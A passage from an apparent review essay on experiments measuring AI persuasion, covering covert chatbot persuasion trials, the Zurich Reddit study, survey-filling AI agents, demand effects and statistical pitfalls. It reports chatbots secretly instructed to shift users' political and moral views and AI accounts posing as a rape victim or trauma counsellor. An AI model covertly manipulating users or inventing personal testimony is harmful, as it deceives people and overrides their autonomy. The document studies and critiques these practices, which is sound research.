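Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect on sponsored choices by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large one. Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect of the warning and labels, but their figures imply a 95% interval from about 12 points fewer sponsored choices to 1 point more, so disclosure may have reduced them somewhat. Hiding the chatbot's intent reduced sponsored choices by a third, presumably because its persuasion had to be less forceful.

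Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created real conviction. But more than 60% preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, which could also mean that the chatbot was mostly steering people between books they didn't much want. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of everyone who had talked to a persuading chatbot switched from the book to the dollar.

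### Eight weeks of covert argument

The shoppers had come to choose a book, so the chatbot could recommend one immediately. A company that wanted its chatbot to change users' politics would usually have to wait for an opportunity. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, powered by DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

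Participants first used the service for four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They could bring over their preferences from the AI they normally used. During this time their average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone;
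- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot;
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The researchers chose basic income because it touches on many everyday subjects and few Americans have firm views on it, both of which should make persuasion easier.

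After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412). On a five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The covert arguments shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

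### Exposure and potency

Many people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned the subject to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, the share had risen to 60%, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

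The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% who never met the topic. If the instructions had no effect on those people, then

0.034 = 0.60 × (average effect on exposed users),

which makes the effect on exposed users about 0.057 SD. If the instructions also nudged some of the others, perhaps by changing how the chatbot talked about poverty, the effect on exposed users was smaller still.

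The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the covert campaign, and limited exposure explains only part of that gap. If a covert mention had been as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching 60% of people would have produced an average effect of about 0.22 SD (0.60 × 0.36). Exposure accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1/0.60). The remaining factor of about 6 (0.36/0.057) arises because covert mentions were less persuasive to the people they reached.

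Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because they counted people as exposed to persuasion only if the chatbot argued for its assigned side. It often failed to do this when assigned to argue against basic income, and tended to mention the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. Under this stricter definition, the instructions raised exposure by 51 percentage points instead of 60, so the same overall effect is attributed to fewer people. The interval runs from 0 to 0.136 SD, and even its upper end is well below 0.36.

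The covert arguments may have had low potency partly because they were short. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. But users who encountered the assigned side at all encountered it in an average of 2.7 conversations, or perhaps 150 words in total. Length alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, though 150 words scattered over several weeks may persuade less than 212 words in one sitting, when the user has to respond to them.

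Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the last 24 hours, the covert instructions had an effect of 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD per persuaded user. These people may differ from the rest, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating the figure as causal. If it were causal, the fading of the effect over time would explain some of the gap, but the covert arguments would still be less than half as effective as the open conversation.

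More exposure did not clearly produce more persuasion. The researchers used people's conversations before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would get a chance to raise basic income. The third with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. However, an experiment of this size could easily miss the expected difference. If the whole 0.034 SD effect came from an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, each one added about 0.03 SD. The two groups differed by about one conversation, so the expected difference between them is also roughly 0.03 SD.

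### Was the chatbot capable of persuading anyone?

A small effect might only mean that the researchers picked a weak model or wrote poor instructions. They tested the models before the launch in an experiment with 1,000 people from Prolific. One open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, so both models could persuade people who had agreed to discuss the subject.

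In another test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot during the four weeks of familiarisation. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it was told to give both sides. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was still 0.10 SD three weeks later, but after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

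Hidden instructions can therefore work on this platform when people discuss the topic. The test is weaker evidence about the instructions used for basic income, because the social media instructions were far more forceful. Under them, the chatbot had to make the full case for social media, avoid volunteering any harms and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The difference between 0.17 SD and the 0.068 SD per persuaded user could be due to the more forceful instructions as much as to the choice of topic.

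### What the users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also about 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they trusted their chatbot, and they sent about the same number of messages.

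The open conversation was much more conspicuous, raising the rating for trying to persuade by 1.55 SD and the rating for bias by 1.28 SD compared with a neutral chat. The covert campaign had about a tenth of the open conversation's influence and aroused about a tenth as much suspicion. On this rough comparison, hiding the attempt did little to increase influence relative to suspicion.

Velez and colleagues think a company would face the same trade-off. To persuade more, its chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would notice. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that had received covert ones, then scored both with a program trained to predict users' preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Outside auditors could also catch a hidden campaign by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and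 watching for changes in its answers.

### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, since a chatbot can't make its users talk about politics. Only 0.7% of the conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although it was an election year and the users were registered voters. They cite an analysis by Anthropic in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of Claude's conversations in the United States. Their experiment also favored the chatbot in some ways, by paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week and adding features that created openings for its arguments.

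Other features of the study may have led it to understate the effect. Participants had known the chatbot for only a month, while some people have used the same assistant for years. They had also learned from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. The company in this scenario changed only the chatbot's written instructions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that post-training (further training after a model's main training on text) raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% but made the models less accurate. A 51% increase would still leave the covert effect at about 0.05 SD. A company would gain more by influencing answers on dozens of related topics, although auditors would then have more to find.

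Eight weeks may also be too short for influence to build up. The weekly surveys showed no sign that it was growing, but most of the covert group had not encountered the topic until the last three weeks. The researchers had planned a second survey a month later but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small. Nobody knows whether that effect lasted.

The field experiment's most important limit as evidence about AI's authority is that users had asked about something else when the chatbot slipped in a remark about basic income. People who ask a chatbot which book to buy have already decided to hear its opinion, and Salvi and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation. They cite an estimate that 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI assistance in December 2025. The field experiment is good evidence that covert political persuasion is hard to deliver in passing,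 but it provides little evidence about how far people follow an assistant on questions they bring to it themselves.

### Elections and online campaigns

If AI persuades so well in studies, its effects should be visible in politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and found almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

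Election results are a crude measure of persuasion. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. Viewers also can't question or argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI, so its failure is poor evidence about how well AI persuades people in conversation.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more informative. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Even if every one of them moved by 12.9 points, as much as the people who talked to an AI in the expert comparison, the average effect on the targeted voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. This effect is small mainly because of low exposure, whereas the effect in the eight-week experiment was small mainly because of low potency.

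Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI may have missed better operations. Tadepalli argues that persuasion is easier in studies, because participants have volunteered their attention and tend to trust the AI by default.

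Simon (2026) makes a similar argument about attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than the difference in cost between a chatbot's time and a canvasser's.

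Linch likewise gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch also describes AI persuasion working outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The AI's accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users, sometimes by inventing a personal history, such as being a rape victim. Few experimenters would let their chatbot tell such lies, so laboratory studies may underestimate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve. The forum's users also wanted to hear an argument, whereas the campaign chatbots lacked such an audience.

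### Persuasion in everyday advice

People who ask a chatbot about their health or work open themselves to its influence, even if nobody has told it to persuade. To study this, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 posts from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and general explanations into opening questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. An LLM played the user in 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional. Another LLM checked the chatbots' replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

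When the chatbots had no instructions to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The chatbots relied mostly on logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People were more likely to appeal to negative emotions or describe their own experience. In conversations about mental health, the chatbots used encouragement in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall.

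The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds. By this count, a chatbot uses a persuasive technique whenever it gives a reason for its answer, and most people would want a reason. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, which leave more room for a technique to appear. Under the definition used here, many of these replies would not count as persuasion, because nothing suggests that the chatbot was meant to change anyone's mind. The audit involved no real users, so it can't show whether the techniques changed a belief or a decision.

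It does show how ordinary answers differ from those of a chatbot told to persuade. With that instruction, the share of replies that encouraged users to think a question through for themselves fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%, while the share that framed the facts favourably rose by 18.4 points. Experiments with persuasive chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to the influence of ordinary ones, even on users who ask for advice and read every word of the answer.

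## What can make these experiments mislead?

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable, on average, at the start. Participants can still quit or answer dishonestly later, and some may not be human. Random assignment also doesn't show that a result for one chatbot on one topic holds for other chatbots or topics.

### Answering to please the researchers

Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a higher fuel tax can guess which way the researchers expect their opinion to move. If they move the slider that way to be helpful, the researchers record persuasion that didn't happen. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. The participant is acting on a guess about what the researchers want, whereas participants in the coins task may have complied because they were obeying the experimenter.

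Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a randomly chosen group of them the hypothesis. In one experiment, participants chose between two news articles, and some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Being told the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it in any of the five experiments. But a 25-cent bonus for confirming it increased the effects by 14 and about 5 percentage points in two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The same bonus had no clear effect on people recruited through a survey company, many of whom could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it.

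Some participants may work out an experiment's purpose without being told. About a third of those who received no hint guessed it correctly from a list. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in the next, but that difference could easily be chance. Mummolo and Peterson calculate that even if a wish to please caused all 6 points, it would inflate a typical effect only from about 18 points to 21.

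Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, also told some participants the hypothesis. This changed what they thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed people's beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks and used the responses to bound demand effects. The bounds averaged 0.13 SD. An effect of that size couldn't account for the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues measured after one open conversation, but it could account for many smaller results.

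These findings may not carry over to a chatbot that openly argues. Mummolo and Peterson explain the lack of demand effects partly by the fact that each participant sees only one version of an experiment, which makes its purpose hard to work out. But a chatbot that spends ten minutes defending a policy makes the expected answer obvious. Mummolo and Peterson also note that demand effects in laboratories came mainly from cues that researchers gave in person, so one would least expect them in an automated survey. A chatbot is automated too, but it replies to people, and they may concede a point to it out of politeness.

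One recent experiment provides evidence against the explanation that participants change their answers simply to please. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice about the chatbot, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a notice that it was an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. If participants had wanted to please, their support should have risen more once they knew the chatbot's aim.

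However, the notice revealed what a campaign wanted, not what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose might conclude that the study tests resistance to manipulation and hold back in order to pass, which would be a demand effect in the opposite direction.

Researchers can reduce the pressure to please by asking participants again weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention the conversation. But real persuasion fades too, so a smaller effect later doesn't show that the first one was fake. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which reports a chatbot experiment, therefore treats effects measured right after the conversation as only upper limits on lasting change.

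With de Quidt and colleagues' more direct method, researchers could tell a random half of participants that they expect people to move towards the chatbot's view, and tell the other half that they expect people to move away from it. If the first half moves 12 points towards the chatbot's view and the second moves 8, participants with no wish to please the researchers should move between 8 and 12 points. This assumes that being told what the researchers expect influences participants at least as much as their own guesses would have.

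### Participants who are not human, or not alone

Many of the experiments described so far recruited participants online without meeting them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to fill in surveys as an invented person with a fixed age, income and party. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless participants. When Westwood gave it tasks that are easy for an AI but not for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time.

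The agent was also good at guessing a study's purpose. In an experiment on support for attacking another country, which Mummolo and Peterson had used, it guessed correctly in 85% of trials with one version and 96% with the other. AI agents could therefore reintroduce demand effects, which human participants rarely show.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the agents in the treatment group still react to the treatment. Suppose a chatbot moves real people by 4 points, but a tenth of the sample consists of agents that report moving by 20. The measured effect is

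0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 points.

If the agents never change their answers, it is 3.6 points.

Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but did not show that many agents do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent would also have to open an account, build a credible history and pass a platform's identity checks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, one such platform, and another used to advise it.

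Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They used five tests that few humans fail, such as checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect and 41.0% on MTurk. Each sample had about 200 respondents, so the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. People at home may also fail because they look up answers or paste text, so not every failure necessarily came from an AI.

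The suspicious responses changed at least one result. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After they removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which no longer clearly differed from the in-person average. Very sophisticated agents could have escaped detection. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped every time, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

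Prolific funded a check that found even fewer agents. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders test its detector. Fraud by humans is an older problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

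Real participants may also consult an AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Experiments on AI advice are especially vulnerable because people in the control group, who are given no advice, can ask a chatbot in another window. Suppose people get 60% of quiz questions right alone and 75% with an AI. If a third of the control group secretly uses an AI and also gets 75% right, the control group as a whole scores 65%, and the measured benefit shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.

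Researchers can choose platforms with low failure rates, keep changing their tests and repeat important experiments in person. They should also screen participants before assigning them to groups. If they screen afterwards, the treatment may affect who fails, so the groups may no longer be comparable.

### When one group loses more people

Experiments can also mislead when people quit one group more often than another. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, presented an LLM to some participants as an AI and to others as a human expert. In the expert group, 47.5% dropped out, compared with 42.7% in the AI group, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

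Dropout can create an effect even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine that 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy, and 1,000 others talk to one about gardening. In each group, half support the policy at 70 out of 100 and half at 30, so the average is 50. Neither chatbot persuades anyone, but the first annoys opponents of the policy, and 250 of them quit. The average among those who remain in that group is

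(500 × 70 + 250 × 30) / 750 ≈ 56.7.

The gardening group still averages 50, so the chatbot appears to have raised support by 6.7 points.

Researchers who had asked for people's opinions beforehand would notice that no individual had changed. But first answers don't always reveal the problem. Suppose the chatbot moves half of its 1,000 users 10 points towards its view and the other half 10 points away, so the true average effect is zero. If half of those it repels leave before the final question, the rest have moved by an average of

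(500 × 10 − 250 × 10) / 750 ≈ 3.3 points.

Dropout can also bias the results when both groups lose the same share of people. In the first example, if 250 supporters had also left the gardening group out of boredom, both groups would have lost a quarter of their members. The averages would then have been 56.7 and 43.3, a false effect of 13.3 points. Researchers therefore need to compare who left, as well as how many. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and a check of 20 characteristics recorded beforehand found no clear sign that the people who stayed differed between groups.

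When dropout is unequal between groups, researchers can test how much it could affect the result. Boissin and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original belief, and still found no significant difference between the two labels. This assumption is cautious if the people who left would have moved at least slightly towards the AI's view, but not if the conversation had pushed them the other way.

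A harsher test calculates the result as if all the missing people had given the lowest possible answer, then as if they had all given the highest. In the first example, the full group's average would be 42.5 if the 250 missing people had all answered 0 and 67.5 if they had all answered 100. Compared with the gardening group's 50, the chatbot's effect could be anything from −7.5 to +17.5 points. Because this range is so wide, it's better to prevent the loss, for example by paying people to answer the final questions even if they abandon the conversation.

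Preventing people from leaving can also distort the results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Outside a study, some people would close the window as soon as they read that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, so the notice might protect people more than the experiment could show.

### One topic, one prompt, one model

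An experiment with thousands of participants may still test only one chatbot on one topic. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested two models and found that one changed attitudes to basic income almost 50% more than the other. Part of that gap could be chance, but a researcher who tested only one model could not have found the gap at all.

The results can also depend on which side the chatbot argues. In the main experiment, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 SD against it, but moved opponents only 0.22 SD in favour. The covert arguments moved opponents more (0.057 SD) than supporters (0.022 SD). Covert persuasion would have seemed about a quarter as effective as an open conversation if the researchers had tested only arguments for basic income, and about a twentieth as effective if they had tested only arguments against it. These estimates are uncertain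 because each comes from only part of the sample.

Small changes in the instructions matter too. In the first draft of the covert prompt, the chatbot mentioned basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations when it was meant to argue for it, but only 2 of 40 when it was meant to argue against it. The researchers rewrote the prompt to narrow the gap, but some of it remained.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the error that comes from testing too few topics. Suppose an AI's true effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. An experiment on one randomly chosen topic then estimates the average effect across topics with a standard error of at least 4 points, even with a million participants. With 60 randomly chosen topics, the choice of topics contributes only 4/√60, or about 0.5 points, to the standard error.

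This calculation assumes that researchers choose topics at random. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately picked 60 topics on which an earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion. That made sense for testing whether a notice reduces persuasion, but their 12.6-point figure probably overstates the effect on an average issue. Models are harder to sample than topics because nobody can test next year's models. Researchers can at least use several current models from different companies and publish the full prompts, so that others can repeat the experiment when new models appear.

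### Averaging unlike studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies into one estimate, which can seem to solve the problem of narrow experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of LLMs with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The LLMs' average advantage was 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09) in Hedges' *g*, the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

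A reader might conclude that LLMs and people are equally persuasive. But the studies measured very different things:

| What people saw | Model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments during a quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether people chose the answer that the persuader defended |
| Conversations about politics | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Change in attitude |
| Stories about health | GPT-4 | Support for a policy, or what people intended to do |
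| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Agreement with a claim |
| Messages in favour of vaccination | GPT-3 | How effective people thought the messages were |
| Messages about policies | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Support for the policy |

Converting results to standard deviations puts them on the same scale, but they can still measure different things. Ratings of a vaccination message measure how persuasive people think it is, not its actual effect. In the quiz, some people who chose the persuader's answer would have chosen it anyway.

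Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means about three-quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The narrow confidence interval describes only the average. If LLMs were 0.3 SD more persuasive than people in half of all settings and 0.3 SD less persuasive in the other half, the average difference would be zero even though LLMs and people were not equally persuasive in any setting.

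Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why results varied between studies by looking at the AI model, the topic area and whether people read one message or had a conversation. None of these factors had a clear effect on its own, but a statistical model that included all three explained 82% of the variation. That statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results. It implied that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models when format and topic area are held constant. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting chance patterns.

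Their search ended in May 2025, so the average doesn't cover the newer models that beat expert debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. An average would be more informative if it included only studies with similar models, formats and outcomes. Research groups could make this easier by agreeing on a common set of topics and questions before they collect data.

### Why measured trust doesn't explain persuasion

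Researchers often want to know why a message worked as well as whether it did. They may randomly assign people to a message, ask how much they trust its source, and then measure their attitudes. In a *mediation analysis*, they estimate how much the message raised trust and how strongly trust predicts attitudes among people who received the same message. They multiply these two estimates and call the result the part of the effect that went through trust.

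An analysis of how much of a message's effect comes through trust can fail because the researchers randomized the message but not the trust. Suppose a message raises everyone's trust by 1 point and, purely through its arguments, everyone's support for a policy by 5 points. Half the participants are agreeable people, who rate their trust 2 points higher and their support 6 points higher than the rest do, whichever message they read. Among people who read the same message, each extra point of trust therefore goes with 3 extra points of support. The analysis multiplies those 3 points by the 1-point rise in trust and attributes 3 of the 5 points to trust, although trust contributed nothing.

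Cause and effect may also be reversed, since people who find an argument convincing may come to trust whoever made it. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

A field experiment on social media shows how tempting it is to infer that trust causes persuasion when the two rise together. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged young Americans to follow progressive creators who posted either mainly or only occasionally about politics. People trusted the less political creators more, and each of those creators' political videos seemed to have a larger effect. Persuasion was also greatest among people who trusted their creators most. Chmel and colleagues conclude that trust helped to persuade the participants.

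Trust may explain why each political video from the less political creators seemed more powerful, but the experiment randomized which creators people followed, not how much people trusted them. The two kinds of creator also differed in style and subject. The less political ones made far fewer political videos, so if the first few videos on a subject have most of the effect, each of theirs would seem more powerful even without extra trust.

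Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were more careful. People who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more in their minds, which might explain why it persuaded them less. But the researchers asked about this only after measuring attitudes, and they say they can't make causal claims about the chain of effects.

To test whether trust in a chatbot affects its influence, researchers have to vary that trust at random. They could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a reason to trust the chatbot, such as a record of correct answers, and then have it make the same argument to everyone. If it persuades that half more, something about the record increased its influence. But a good record may also suggest that this particular argument is correct, which would violate information equivalence, so researchers should try to raise trust in several unrelated ways.

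Such an experiment shows that trust can increase persuasion, but not how much of the original message's effect went through trust. Suppose the message raises trust by 2 points in half of the people, but trust doesn't affect their opinions. The other half would increase their support by 6 points for each extra point of trust, but the message doesn't raise their trust. Separate experiments would correctly find that the message raises trust by 1 point on average, and that each point of trust adds 3 points of support on average. Multiplying these averages gives an estimated effect through trust of 3 points, although the actual effect through trust is zero.

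### Deception and consent

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by not telling people that they are in an experiment. People who don't know this behave as they normally would and can't try to please the researchers, but they also can't refuse to take part.

University of Zurich researchers took this approach on the forum r/ChangeMyView, where they secretly used AI accounts to argue with users. Over several months, the accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments. Before some of these comments were written, another AI model guessed the age, gender, ethnicity and politics of the user receiving the reply from that user's earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had finished, and the moderators told users in April 2025.

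The moderators objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and said they would have refused permission. Users had come to talk to other people, and some had unknowingly discussed personal matters with a machine that claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment immoral and illegal.

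The researchers replied that the forum's users invite others to challenge their views, and that telling the users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially said the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but the researchers then decided not to publish them.

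The researchers' strongest argument is that they needed evidence from ordinary use. Their defence of the false identities is weaker, because someone who asks for counterarguments has not agreed to read invented testimony about rape. Checking each comment for harmful content doesn't answer that objection if the harm lies in the deception. The researchers also didn't need these particular lies to study their question, since they could have hidden that an AI was writing without giving it a traumatic past.

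The deception also limited what anyone could learn from the experiment. A comment from a supposed trauma counsellor might persuade people because of its reasons, the counsellor's apparent expertise or sympathy for the counsellor, and the results can't separate these effects. The researchers measured success by the marks that users award when a comment changes their mind, because they couldn't survey people who didn't know they were in a study. They compared the AI with the forum's other users, but they didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. Because they never formally published the study, other researchers can't check the data and analysis as they normally would.

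Covert influence is a problem even when people have agreed to take part in a study. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot secretly instructed to shift people's moral judgments. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as a neutral chatbot, and the researchers took this as a sign that they didn't notice the influence. If such changes last, participants leave with altered values they never agreed to, so researchers owe them an explanation and perhaps an attempt to undo the effect, like the one Costello and colleagues made with their second AI.

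As a compromise, Velez and colleagues' consent form included a general warning about persuasive material. This gave people more choice about taking part than the Reddit experiment did, but it may have made participants warier and discouraged the most suspicious people from joining. Researchers can also explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. But unequal dropout becomes a problem again if more people withdraw from the deceived group than from the control group.

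## Which experiments would tell the theories apart?

Existing studies leave open whether what an AI says replaces people's own evidence or adds to it, why an AI's past errors reduce its influence in some studies but not others, and whether an assistant gains authority over months of use. Three proposed experiments, each borrowing from published designs, could help answer these questions: a jar experiment, a track-record experiment and a six-month experiment.

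### How many people does an experiment need?

Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people on an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect d must be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

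Velez and colleagues measured an effect of 0.36 SD after one open conversation. Detecting an effect that large takes about 123 people per group, while detecting the 0.034 SD effect of their covert campaign takes about 13,800. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters and had 2,566 people in their main analysis. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 13,800 would take about 53 million emails.

Telling theories apart usually requires detecting an *interaction*, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose a good track record raises an AI's influence by 0.45 SD when people get feedback and by 0.27 SD when they don't. The average effect is 0.36 SD, and about 250 people are enough to detect it. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.18 SD. Its standard error is twice that of the average effect, because each of the two effects comes from only half the participants.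 With half the effect and twice the error, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people, or about 4,000.

A three-way interaction is even harder to estimate. Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback changes the effect of a track record more in conversations than with bare hints. With 420 students, they found no clear difference, but their estimate implies a wide 95% interval. The factor by which feedback multiplies the record's effect on the odds of switching could be anywhere from about a third as large in conversations as with bare hints to 25 times as large.

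Asking people the same question beforehand reduces the required sample size. If first and final answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 36% of the original. Several earlier answers work better than one because random fluctuations partly cancel out.

Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's opinion on basic income and for other background information. Their standard error for the covert campaign was 0.018. Without the adjustment, and with an outcome SD of 1, it would have been about 0.040. Since (0.018/0.040)² is about 0.2, the adjustment improved precision about as much as a fivefold increase in sample size would. It would reduce the 13,800 people needed per group to about 2,800. Even with it, their experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 0.05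 SD or more.

### Does the AI's word replace a person's own evidence?

If people treat an AI as an authority whose word replaces their own reasons (pre-emption), their final answers should stop depending on those reasons. In the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues, each 10-point increase in the first estimate went with an increase of at least 7 points in the final one. This seems to count against pre-emption, but the researchers measured the first estimates rather than assigning them. Participants may have stuck to a number because they had just entered it. They may also not have regarded an AI that was right 76% of the time as an authority.

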